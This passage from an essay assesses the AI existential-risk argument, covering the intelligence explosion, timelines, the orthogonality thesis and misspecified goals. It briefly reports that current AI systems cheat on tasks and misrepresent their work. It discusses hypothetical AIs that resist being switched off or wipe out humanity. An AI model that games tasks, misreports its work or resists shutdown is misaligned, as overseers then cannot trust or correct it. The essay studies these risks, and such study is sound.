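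Pinker is also right that intelligence can't replace observation and experiment. Even a very intelligent AI couldn't deduce a cure for cancer by reasoning alone. In biology, an experiment can take months, which limits how fast any researcher can go. This matters much less in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check thousands of attempts in a day, and AI research is largely programming.

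### Does every improvement make the next one harder?

Alexander's series of GPTs could keep improving forever without reaching the human level if the improvements shrank quickly enough. The computer scientist Toby Walsh makes this point in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016).

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives the most careful version of this objection, with five reasons to doubt Good's intelligence explosion.

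1. **It is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence.** Fast growth usually calms down. In 1960 a famous model of world population, which had been growing faster and faster, projected that it would become infinite by 2026.
2. **Good ideas get harder to find.** Research is like fishing in a pond where the easy fish go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s it produced less than one.
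3. **One bottleneck is enough.** If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process without limit and cannot speed up the rest, the whole process gets only ten times faster.
4. **Physics sets limits.** The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chips overheat if engineers push too much power through them.
5. **Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.** The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

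Thorstad also disputes Chalmers's evidence that design ability keeps pace with intelligence. Chalmers pointed out that Turing, whose abilities were only somewhat greater than the average person's, helped to invent the computer, while the average person designed nothing of the kind. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make, so it is no evidence of what happens after many rounds of improvement. Plenty of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

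This is a fair criticism of Chalmers. But the fishing argument, which sounds like the most damaging of the five, doesn't show that growth will slow down. Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find no matter who is looking, but in an intelligence explosion each new idea also increases the number of researchers looking.

A small example shows how these two effects compete. Suppose an AI company has replaced all its researchers with AI systems. Each time its software becomes twice as good, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers, and together they do twice as much work in a month. The first doubling takes a year. Each later doubling takes more work than the one before, because the easy ideas are found first.

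| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the first three doublings | Time for ten doublings | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12, 9 and 6.75 months | Just under 4 years | Speeds up |
| 2 times as much | 12, 12 and 12 months | 10 years | Stays steady |
| 3 times as much | 12, 18 and 27 months | About 113 years | Fades |

Ideas get harder to find in every row. The break-even value is 2, because the workforce doubles each time. Below it, the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems, and above it they fall further and further behind. (In the top row, the doublings would get so short that infinitely many of them fit into four years. That can't happen, so some physical limit would have to end the process first.)

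Thorstad's main example comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). Engineers have long doubled the density of computer chips about every two years, and keeping this up takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But that increase was spread over about twenty doublings, so each one took only about 15 percent more work than the last, which is far below the break-even value. People designed the chips, and denser chips don't produce more people, so progress in chip design never exploded.

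Yudkowsky made a similar point in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He thought the history of chips, in which unchanging human brains designed faster hardware, was a poor guide to what would happen if the designers themselves ran on that hardware. He also noted that our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over the past three million years or so, and he saw no sign that each improvement had been much harder for natural selection to produce than the last.

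Chollet denies that bigger brains explain our success, arguing that most of human intelligence lies in culture and tools. He also argues that science is already a self-improving system, and that it needs ever more effort just to keep a steady pace. A person raised alone in a forest wouldn't invent calculus, but a chimpanzee raised in a human home doesn't learn it either, so the brain must account for part of the difference. Science is also a limited test of self-improvement, because it has improved nearly everything scientists use except their brains.

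What matters is where AI research falls in the table. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, review the evidence. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. They describe the balance with a number *r*, which is roughly how many times software quality doubles when the total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. (The three rows of the table correspond to values of about 1.7, 1 and 0.6.)

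The best estimates they found put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Based on averages from those estimates, each doubling would take 76 percent as long as the last. Within about a year and a half of full automation, AI would be improving ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take five weeks.

These estimates are very rough. In two of the three areas, the range of plausible values includes numbers below 1, and in one it goes down to 0.38. The data also come from years in which companies were rapidly adding computing power, so the estimates may be too high because they include gains that came from bigger computers rather than better ideas. Other errors could make them too low. It also isn't clear how to measure software quality, since a model can improve by doing old tasks more cheaply or by doing new ones, and Chan and colleagues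 admit that they don't know how to weigh these against each other. Kelly and Pinker have a point here, because an intelligence explosion, unlike superintelligence itself, requires a quantity that can grow.

Thorstad's third reason, bottlenecks, is harder to answer than the second. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to the computers on which AI researchers run their experiments. If extra researchers can't make up for a shortage of computers, adding a million of them would mostly lengthen the wait for computers, and the intelligence explosion would fizzle. Chan and colleagues think the outcome depends on whether new ideas need testing at the scale of the largest models or whether small experiments are enough, and they don't have enough data to say which. Training runs, which can take three months or more, may also slow progress.

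A bottleneck isn't necessarily reassuring, though. In Thorstad's own example, the process still gets ten times faster, which in AI would mean a decade of progress in a year.

The fifth reason depends on the choice of scale. Thorstad notes that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in chess programs' Elo ratings. But a 400-point lead in Elo corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1, and an 800-point lead to about 100 to 1. A program that gains the same number of points every year therefore multiplies its odds against any given person. Linear gains took chess programs from losing to club players to beating the world champion in 1997, and the programs kept improving after that.

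Thorstad may still be right that no intelligence explosion will happen. That would be good news, because people would have longer to notice and correct mistakes. But it wouldn't refute premise 1 or premise 2, since neither mentions an explosion. Companies have made AI much more capable every year with mostly human researchers, and if they continue, they could reach superintelligence without an explosion.

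### Can it wait?

In 2015 Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's deep learning team, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, which might be a problem one day, though nobody has set foot there yet. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, replied in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the comparison ignores the effort going into AI. Some of the richest companies in the world are trying to build AI that can do everything people can, while nobody is trying to overpopulate Mars. Russell thought a better comparison was planning to move the whole human race to Mars without asking what anyone would breathe there.

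He also argued that the right time to start depends on how long the solution will take as well as how distant the danger is. If astronomers saw a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in fifty years, nobody would suggest waiting until year forty-five to start work on deflecting it. Ng's remark is a good objection only if controlling a superintelligence would be quick, or if early work would be useless because we know so little about what a superintelligence will be like. The second possibility was serious in 2015, but it is less so now that researchers can experiment on systems that already write most of the code at the companies that build them.

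The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016) that controlling superintelligence is an unsolved problem we can reasonably expect to solve. He thinks engineers who understand AI well enough to build a superintelligence will probably understand it well enough to make it safe, so we shouldn't delay the benefits for fear of an unlikely disaster. Past technologies give this argument some support. Flying, for example, was very dangerous in early aircraft but is very safe in today's airliners.

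But aircraft became safe because investigators could study crashes and engineers could fix what had gone wrong. If the first serious failure of a superintelligence were also the last, nobody could learn from it. Modern AI weakens Agar's argument further, because its makers can build it without understanding it. Agar may be right to expect a solution eventually, but the danger is that superintelligence arrives before it.

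Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, thinks there is no rational basis for concern about superhuman AI. In a video that Häggström (2026) quotes in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, she argues that forecasts of superhuman AI by 2030 rest on the idea that machines will soon build machines smarter than us. She objects that nobody can say what operations the first machines would have to carry out, because nobody knows how to build a machine smarter than us. If anyone did, she argues, they would have built it already.

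Häggström, a researcher at the same institute, answers that this argument would apply to every technology that doesn't exist yet. On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. By Hattiangadi's standard, Rutherford was reasonable, and Szilard and Einstein had no rational basis for warning President Roosevelt about atomic weapons in 1939, six years before the first one exploded.

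The argument is even weaker for AI than for the bomb, because engineers trained GPT-6 without working out beforehand what operations it would need. A modest version of Hattiangadi's claim is correct, since nobody can be confident about when superintelligence will arrive without knowing how to build it. But that uncertainty is no reason to assume it is far off.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI will keep improving but expect its effects to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing new methods, building products that use them, and adopting those products, which is slow. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, banks and courts to be slow to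 trust AI with important decisions, which would give people time to adapt.

This is a good argument against predictions that AI will soon transform every workplace, but it is much less reassuring about superintelligence, because AI companies use AI themselves without waiting for hospitals and courts to adopt it. According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote a few percent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026. A company could automate its research almost completely before the average hospital had even chosen an AI system. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a very capable AI would gain much power over the world, which challenges premise 5.

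### The record so far

For most of the history of AI, optimistic forecasts were wrong. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000, and in 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a man could do. Someone who dismissed every such forecast until about 2015 would nearly always have been right.

More recently, sceptics have had to explain themselves. In 2023, Alexander recalls, Pinker noted that chatbots couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and in the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that AI would "improve exponentially". The best systems that year could complete only those AI research tasks that take a person seconds. Today's best can complete ones that take experts hours or days, according to Chan and colleagues. The research organisation METR has found that the length of the tasks AI can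 complete has grown exponentially, doubling about every seven months at first and about every three months since 2024.

Computing power was also growing rapidly in those years, so the trend doesn't show that AI is already driving its own progress. Thorstad could say that companies are spending more and more on each new advance. But the trend does count against people who were sure that AI was about to stall.

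The solution to the Navier–Stokes problem is a more dramatic sign of progress, because generations of mathematicians had already worked on it. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can immediately check whether the AI's argument works. Chan and colleagues think that AI could become superhuman in mathematics long before it becomes superhuman in general.

Other abilities lag behind. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. Current systems also sometimes cheat on a task or misrepresent what they have done, so a person has to step in. A system that gets stuck on bugs its makers can fix is not superintelligent and can't yet run a research group alone.

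Forecasts differ on how long this will last. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, points out that *AI 2027* had named 2027 as the single most likely year, which was then only six weeks away. The report's median estimates were somewhat later. Chan and colleagues project that, if the recent trend in task length continues, by the middle of 2028 AI will be able to complete AI research projects that take people months. They think companies might fully automate AI research within the next few years.

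A trend that began only in 2024 is weak evidence for such striking forecasts, which could easily be wrong by several years. But premise 2 would be false only if they were wrong by several decades, and no one has given a good reason to be confident that they are.

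## Would a smarter AI be more moral?

Many people expect a superintelligence to be good because they think a mind that far surpassed ours in science should surpass ours in ethics too. It would see that killing everyone is wrong, so it wouldn't do it. If they are right, premise 3 of the risk argument is harmless, because even if engineers failed to give an AI the goals they intended, a sufficiently intelligent AI would drop any bad goal once it had thought about it.

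### The objection in full

Spelled out, the objection has three premises.

1. There are moral truths.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them.
3. An intelligent agent that discovers them would act on them.

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. According to a realist, slavery was wrong even in societies where nearly everyone approved of it. Moral internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. If someone says they ought to visit a sick friend but feels no motivation to go, an internalist will doubt that they mean it.

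Ordinary internalism isn't enough for the objection, because a stronger motive can override a moral one. Many people sincerely believe they should give more to charity but buy a new phone instead. The objection works only if the moral motive overrides the others, at least in a superintelligence when lives are at stake. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls the full set of assumptions the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and philosophers dispute every one of them.

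Human history seems to support the objection, since many societies gave up slavery and witch trials as education and open argument spread. In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, the philosophy blogger Adelstein (Bentham's Bulldog) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who argues that people who think goals and intelligence are independent in practice "can't regard education, knowledge, and enlightenment as instruments for moral betterment". Aaronson also says that the professors who became Nazis were mostly second-rate scholars who resented better ones, with exceptions such as the physicist Pascual Jordan.

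A commenter on Adelstein's essay explains moral progress differently. Knowledge helps people achieve the goals they have, and most people already have some moral goals. A child who learns that stealing hurts the victim may stop because the child already cared about other people's feelings, while a psychopath who learns the same fact may keep stealing. If this is right, history shows what reasoning does for creatures who start out with some sympathy for one another, and it is poor evidence about a machine that starts out with none. The objection also holds only if high intelligence guarantees good behaviour, and even one of Aaronson's exceptions, such as a brilliant Nazi, is enough to show that it doesn't in humans.

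### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky, who now expects superintelligence to kill everyone, once thought it would be bound to do the right thing. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, one of a series of autobiographical posts from 2008, he recalls coming across the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1996, as a teenager, and deciding to spend his life bringing one about. When someone asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he thought the answer was obvious. He had used his intelligence to work out his own ethics, and a chimpanzee couldn't have followed the reasoning, so he concluded that superintelligence would bring "supermorality".

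By 1997 he had a more elaborate argument, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. In symbols, let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning, and let V(A) be the value that an action A would have if it did. If life has no meaning, every action is worth zero, so the expected value of A is

p × V(A) + (1 − p) × 0 = p × V(A)

As long as there is some chance that life has meaning, the action that would be best if it does also has the highest expected value, so people can ignore the possibility that life is meaningless when deciding what to do. The young Yudkowsky thought that working out the meaning of life was probably too hard for human beings, and concluded that they should build a superintelligence to do it. To anyone who warned that it might wipe out humanity, he answered that either wiping out humanity was the right thing to do, or nothing was right, in which case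 building the machine couldn't be wrong.

In December 1998 Yudkowsky defended this view against Bostrom on a mailing list. Bostrom pointed out that some very intelligent people are also very wicked. He argued that a superintelligence might recognise what was good without being motivated to do it, so its makers should build in strong moral drives that placed great value on human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that this was "exactly the wrong answer". He feared that any error in the values people chose would grow as the AI became more intelligent, and he wanted to program it to look for correct values instead. He also thought it would be immoral to make sure that superintelligences were kind to people.

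Yudkowsky's doubts began in 2000 with what seemed a minor problem. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he explains that it occurred to him that some people might prefer not to be killed even if life had no meaning. Brian Atkins, who was funding his institute, was probably one of them. Yudkowsky felt he owed it to Atkins to design a fallback morality, in case superintelligences didn't get any goals from pure logic. He had never had to work out in technical detail how an AI would get a moral goal, and once he tried, morality began to seem less mysterious.

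Eliezer Yudkowsky gave up his belief that a smarter AI would be more moral in about 2002. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he traces the change to a science-fiction story he was writing about a physical effect that forced certain outcomes without any thought. He noticed that the imaginary effect, natural selection and human intelligence all steer the future into a narrow range of outcomes. He called anything that does this an optimisation process, and realised that a powerful one could steer towards any outcome, such as a universe full of paperclips. He concluded that the AI he had designed in 1997 would have killed everyone for no reason, because it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, including computers with no programs to run.

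His original mistake was to assume that "right" means whatever would compel any mind that understood it. Without that assumption, his answer to the people who warned of extinction fails, because wiping out humanity could be wrong and the superintelligence could still do it.

### Could any argument persuade every mind?

In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), Yudkowsky disputes the assumption that a smarter AI would be more moral. A mind is a physical system, and accepting an argument is an event inside it. Suppose a machine accepts some moral argument when one of its transistors outputs +3 volts. An engineer could build a nearly identical machine with an extra part that changes the output to −3 volts, and this machine would reject the argument. Yudkowsky also considers all the minds that could be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. There are about 2<sup>1,000,000,000,000</sup>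 possible specifications, so the claim that every such mind would accept a given argument has an enormous number of chances to be false.

He thinks people resist this conclusion because they picture a reasonable ghost inside the machine, who reads the program and refuses to follow the bad parts. But in his words, "The code is not given to the AI; the code *is* the AI." An AI might well examine its own goals and reject them, but only if its design led it to do so.

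This argument is sometimes used against moral realism, but it can't refute it. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* points out that the argument also applies to mathematics and science. For any proof that 2 + 2 = 4, some possible mind would reject it, but that doesn't make arithmetic a matter of opinion. Yudkowsky himself gives an example from statistics, in which someone who has drawn four red balls and one white ball from a barrel might put the chance that the next ball is red at 5/7. Another mind could follow the laws of probability just as strictly and say 2/7, because it started with different assumptions about the barrel.

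The comparison with mathematics suggests a better version of the objection. An AI that rejected arithmetic couldn't design a bridge, so it wouldn't be a superintelligence. If rejecting morality were just as disabling, every superintelligence would be moral, even if many less capable minds were not. But it is hard to think of a task that an AI would fail at because it had no objection to theft. It would need to know that people object to theft to predict their behavior reliably, but it could know this without objecting to theft itself.

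### Bostrom's defence

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) wrote that a superintelligence could easily surpass people in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking, but that its designers would choose its initial motivations. His 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the standard defence of this separation between intelligence and motivation. The orthogonality thesis treats intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph, at right angles to each other, and holds that almost every point on the graph represents a possible agent.

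Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. This skill can serve any end, just as a satnav will find the quickest route for an ambulance driver or a burglar. The thesis applies to "more or less" any combination of intelligence and goal because there are a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have room for a very complicated goal, and an intelligent agent whose goal was to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

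Bostrom warns that our experience of other people is a poor guide to what minds in general could want. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains were nearly identical, and their minds were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. Even an alien would probably have evolved, so we could guess that it cared about food, injury or its young, but an AI needn't care about any of these.

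The thesis fits well with a theory of motivation that goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. The belief that it is raining makes you take an umbrella only if you want to stay dry. If Hume was right, an AI could believe every moral truth and still do nothing about it, because it had no desire to act morally.

Many philosophers think Hume was wrong and that some beliefs, perhaps moral ones, can motivate people by themselves. Bostrom describes three ways the orthogonality thesis could be true even if they are right.

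1. **Other desires could be stronger.** An AI might feel the pull of its moral beliefs and still have some standing desire that always outweighs them.
2. **The AI might never form the beliefs.** Even if moral beliefs motivate everyone who has them, an agent could perhaps be extremely intelligent without acquiring any.
3. **The AI might not have beliefs or desires as we know them.** Its design could be so alien that no part of it worked like a human belief, in which case a theory about what beliefs do wouldn't apply to it.

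The thesis therefore doesn't depend on settling the argument about Hume, though its defenders haven't always been so careful. In a summary quoted by Caplan (2016), Yudkowsky says that "moral internalism is false". Bostrom doesn't need that claim, because an AI could feel the moral motivation that internalists describe and still ignore it if it wanted something else strongly enough. Caplan, an economist whom Yudkowsky was trying to persuade, found the summary full of jargon but agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

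Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality, using an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday. When Tuesday comes he suffers as much as anyone would, but he keeps making the same choice. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but observes that the man could still be brilliant at planning, and might use this ability to move all his painful dental appointments to Tuesdays. In the same way, even if a fully rational agent would have to be moral, an AI could lack whatever faculty full rationality requires and still be superb at getting what it wants.

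Bostrom's claim that intelligence can go with any goal can seem true only by definition, if "intelligence" just means skill at achieving goals. He answers that he wants to predict what AI systems will do, and that this skill is what makes a system powerful. A machine with that skill could kill everyone even if philosophers considered it irrational. But the answer assumes that a machine can have this skill at a superhuman level without also being able to question its own goals, and some critics doubt that it can.

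### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the conclusion of the risk argument doesn't follow from its two premises. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think each premise is true, but in a different sense of "intelligence". The mistake would be like arguing that because feathers are light and nothing light is dark, there are no dark feathers.

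They say the premise about losing control uses "intelligence" in a *general* sense, in which a superintelligence can do everything human minds can, only better. Human minds can step back from a goal and ask whether it is worth pursuing. Someone brought up to count grains of sand, for example, could come to see it as a waste of a life. The premise about goals uses "intelligence" in a purely *instrumental* sense, as the ability to find good means to a given end.

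Müller and Cannon then try using the instrumental sense throughout. Computers already play the board game Go far better than people, and these programs threaten nobody because they have no information about anything beyond the board. To threaten people, a hugely improved Go program would have to be able to think "I cannot win if someone turns me off" and even "killing all humans would improve my chances". But the risk argument also seems to depend on the program never thinking "some things are more important than winning at Go". Müller and Cannon see no good reason why it could have the first two thoughts but not the third.

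Häggström replies that calling a thought "accessible" to an AI is ambiguous. It could mean that the AI can consider the thought, or that it can come to believe it. A superintelligence could certainly consider whether some things matter more than Go, since people can, but it might not conclude that they do. Greater intelligence makes some false conclusions harder to reach, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "matters more" means "matters more by the AI's own standard", and that standard is winning at Go, then the conclusion that something matters more is also false.

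He also describes what would happen if an AI did reflect on its goal. Suppose its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, a common example in this debate, and something prompts it to consider whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal. It can compare the two only by how many paperclips would result from adopting each, and by that standard the goal it already has is nearly always better.

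A paperclip-making AI could change its goal in unusual circumstances. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maker and can read its program. The captor threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems, and promises to maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The paperclip maker works out that giving up its goal will lead to more paperclips, so it does.

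The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow point of view and see that ecosystems are worth more than office supplies. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal" all along, rather than simply to make paperclips. He later admitted that this answer is partly circular. It assumes that a superintelligence can have a fixed goal, which may be impossible if the Moral Realism Tall Order is true.

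Müller and Cannon's own examples show why Häggström still has the stronger argument. They describe an adult who lets a child win at chess after realising that the game is supposed to be fun for both of them. But the adult already cared about the child's enjoyment, and someone who cared only about winning would have no reason to lose. They also contrast a foot soldier, who carries out orders, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. But the general's goal of winning the war hasn't changed. In both cases, people revise a goal because of something else they want. This kind of revision gives an AI a reason to become good only if being good would serve something it already wants.

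Häggström's reply is weaker if the AI has no single clear goal. People don't seem to have one, which may be why they sometimes change direction after thinking about their lives. He attributes this to human confusion, but AI systems produced by training could be just as confused. Such a system might reason its way to better goals or worse ones, and Müller and Cannon's paper doesn't show which is more likely. They accept that a powerful AI with purely instrumental intelligence could do great damage, and they say the risk is worth investigating because they might be wrong.

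### Would a superintelligence see that paperclips are pointless?

Adelstein's essay defends the objection more directly, using the same example of a man who ignores future Tuesdays. Adelstein argues that if the man were fully rational, he would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and he would start caring about Tuesdays. Similarly, Adelstein argues, a machine millions of times more intelligent than the mathematician John von Neumann would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't.

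Adelstein accepts that we can imagine a superintelligence devoted to paperclips, but thinks this proves very little. We can also imagine one that reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, which it rejects, as a few clever people do. But nobody expects a superintelligence to be a creationist, because an AI that is good at reasoning in general should be good at reasoning about biology. Adelstein expects the same of ethics. Natural selection shaped our ancestors to have children, but it also gave them a general ability to reason, which let people question their instincts. An AI clever enough to take over the world would also have to master mathematics, and if it can discover abstract truths about numbers, he sees no reason why it couldn't discover them about right and wrong.

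These comparisons make it more plausible that a superintelligence would *know* the moral truths, if there are any, but they do much less to show that it would act on them. An AI that denied evolution would make worse predictions about bacteria, so training it to predict well would tend to correct the error. But that training would have nothing to correct in an AI that wanted paperclips, because it could still make perfect predictions. Adelstein answers that wanting paperclips is irrational, as ignoring Tuesdays is, and that a fully rational AI wouldn't do it. Bostrom, however, is talking about the ability to achieve results. Training can keep improving that ability and may never make a system fully rational in Adelstein's more demanding sense.

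Adelstein also argues that an AI would learn the value of pleasure by feeling it. People have overcome some of the instincts that evolution gave them, and he thinks a machine with a strong urge to make paperclips could do the same once it had experienced something better. This assumes that the AI is conscious. Adelstein accepts that it might not be, but thinks it could find other ways to work out that pleasure is good. The AI could also learn to value only its own pleasure. He replies that a rational agent would see the difference between itself and others as arbitrary, though he concedes that this is controversial. Intelligent psychopaths care about their own suffering but not about other people's. Adelstein suggests that they may not be fully rational. That is possible, but it means that no level of intelligence we have observed in psychopaths has been enough to make them fully rational.

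Adelstein gives moral realism an 85 percent chance of being true. He adds a wager: if realism is false, nothing matters, so it isn't bad if everyone dies. He gives this reasoning a 50 percent chance of being sound, which leaves a 7.5 percent chance that realism is false and the wager fails. He treats the other 92.5 percent as favourable to his case. But the wager bears only on how people should act, not on whether there are moral truths for an AI to discover, so the figure that matters for predicting an AI's behaviour is still 85 percent.

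The wager also repeats the young Yudkowsky's argument that people can ignore the possibility that life has no meaning. Both have the same problem, which is that someone who thinks morality exists only in human minds can still want very much not to be killed.

After allowing for objections, Adelstein thinks the orthogonality thesis has about an even chance of being true. He advises anyone who was 99 percent sure of extinction and finds his philosophical views plausible to lower their estimate to about 50 percent. The reader in the earlier example gave each of the five premises an 80 percent chance. Halving the figure for premise 3 would cut that reader's total from about 33 percent to about 16 percent. Adelstein puts the chance that AI will end humanity at about 8 percent and says he is still very worried.

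### Possible, easy or likely?

His point about imagination applies to the whole risk argument. All the air in a room could physically rush into one corner, but this is too unlikely to be worth preparing for. Similarly, showing that a superintelligence *could* have terrible goals doesn't show that it probably will. People on both sides often confuse three different claims about intelligence and goals.

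| Claim | Does Bostrom's 2012 paper support it? | Does the risk argument need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Almost any combination of intelligence and final goal is **possible** | Yes, this is the orthogonality thesis | It needs a weaker version |
| Almost any combination is **easy** to build | No, and Bostrom says that the thesis doesn't imply it | No |
| Real training is **likely** to produce bad goals | No | Yes, to show that extinction is likely. To show that there is a serious risk, a fair chance of bad goals is enough |

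In a footnote, Bostrom says that the orthogonality thesis is about what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence a goal that respects human beings might be hard even for people who knew how to make it intelligent. If engineers could easily give it any goal they liked, they could give it a good one, and the argument for risk would be much weaker.

He does add that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values. That was reasonable in 2012, when people usually imagined programmers writing an AI's goal by hand, but now that companies train AI on enormous amounts of human writing, it is much less obvious. Adelstein similarly says that nobody can directly program values into these systems. Another reader of his essay concludes that the thesis is obviously true in principle but obviously false in practice,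 because some combinations are much easier to build than others. This leaves open whether the easy ones are good.

Even the claim about possibility is stronger than the risk argument requires. Premise 3 would still hold if intelligence ruled out paperclips, sand and thousands of other silly goals, so long as it allowed *some* goals that were dangerous to people. Häggström, who credits the idea to the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, suggests thinking of an AI's goal as a point that moves as the AI reflects. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the point could settle almost anywhere. If the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, it will always end up at the true morality. But there might instead be a handful of places where it could settle, some good for people and some terrible. Engineers would then have to find out which were good and start the AI close enough to one of them.

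The orthogonality thesis therefore counters only the view that intelligence guarantees good goals. It provides no evidence about which goals an AI will have. That evidence has to come from how engineers train AI and how the resulting systems behave. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction relies on a claim about training that isn't in Bostrom's paper.

### The true morality might not favour people

Even if a superintelligence discovered and obeyed the true morality, as the objection claims, people would be safe only if that morality protected them, and it might not.

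Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* discusses the example of hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is whichever produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, no matter who feels it. If this theory were true, a superintelligence would have strong reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", Bostrom's word for matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per kilogram and per second. Human brains are very inefficient by this standard, so a perfectly moral AI would take us apart and make hedonium from our atoms. Other moral theories would forbid this, for example by giving every person a right not to be killed. Philosophers haven't agreed on which theory is true, and accepting the objection means trusting a superintelligence to find out and act on the answer.

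Some defenders of the objection accept this consequence. Adelstein thinks that if it were good for an AI to kill us, we should be killed, so nobody ought to worry about it. Müller and Cannon say there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome ethically, though they don't endorse that conclusion, and they doubt that such an outcome should count as a "risk". But human extinction would still be an existential catastrophe, however good the reasons for it. The possibility that it would be right will do little to reassure readers who hoped a moral AI would let people live.

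The objection therefore also depends on a fourth premise, that the true morality favours human survival. Suppose moral realism has an 85 percent chance of being true, which is Adelstein's figure, and each of the other three premises has an 80 percent chance if the ones before it hold. The chance that all four are true is then about 44 percent. That would be a good reason to be less afraid of superintelligence, but even on this generous estimate there is about a 56 percent chance that the objection fails and that an AI's goals depend on how people made it.

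Bostrom also considers what people should do if hedonistic utilitarianism is true but a superintelligence wouldn't automatically follow it. They could choose between what was best for humanity and what was best overall. He suggests a compromise in which the AI would turn nearly all of the accessible universe into hedonium but leave the Milky Way to people and animals. That would give up very little of the possible pleasure, since about a hundred billion other galaxies would remain. But people could choose this compromise only if they knew how to build an AI that would keep to it.

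## Does an AI that understands human values act on them?

An AI could be safe without discovering any moral truths if it understood what people wanted and did it. Many critics think a machine clever enough to be dangerous would almost certainly manage this. They see the disasters in Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's examples as misunderstandings that a child would avoid, and they doubt that a superintelligence would be worse than a child at following a request. If they are right, premise 3 is not a concern, because engineers would only have to tell the AI what they meant.

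### Wishes that go wrong

The instructions people give an AI could differ from what they want. Swoboda and colleagues compare this to the story of King Midas, an example they take from Russell. Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, but he didn't want that to include his food, and he found that he couldn't eat.

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines a machine called the Outcome Pump, which brings about whatever you ask for but doesn't understand why you want it. Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, so you ask the machine to get her out. The building explodes and throws her clear, which kills her. You could ask for her to come out alive, but then she might come out badly burned. The original request sounds safe because a human rescuer would never think of blowing up the building, so you don't think to forbid it.

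Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has several examples of this kind. If engineers told an AI to make people smile, it might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. If they ruled out tampering with faces, it might stimulate the part of the brain that controls the face. If they told it to make people happy, it might put electrodes in people's pleasure centres. Modest goals don't necessarily help. An AI with the goal of making exactly a million paperclips could finish the job and then use up the planet's resources checking its count, because it could never be completely certain it hadn't made a mistake.

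### Too clever to misunderstand?

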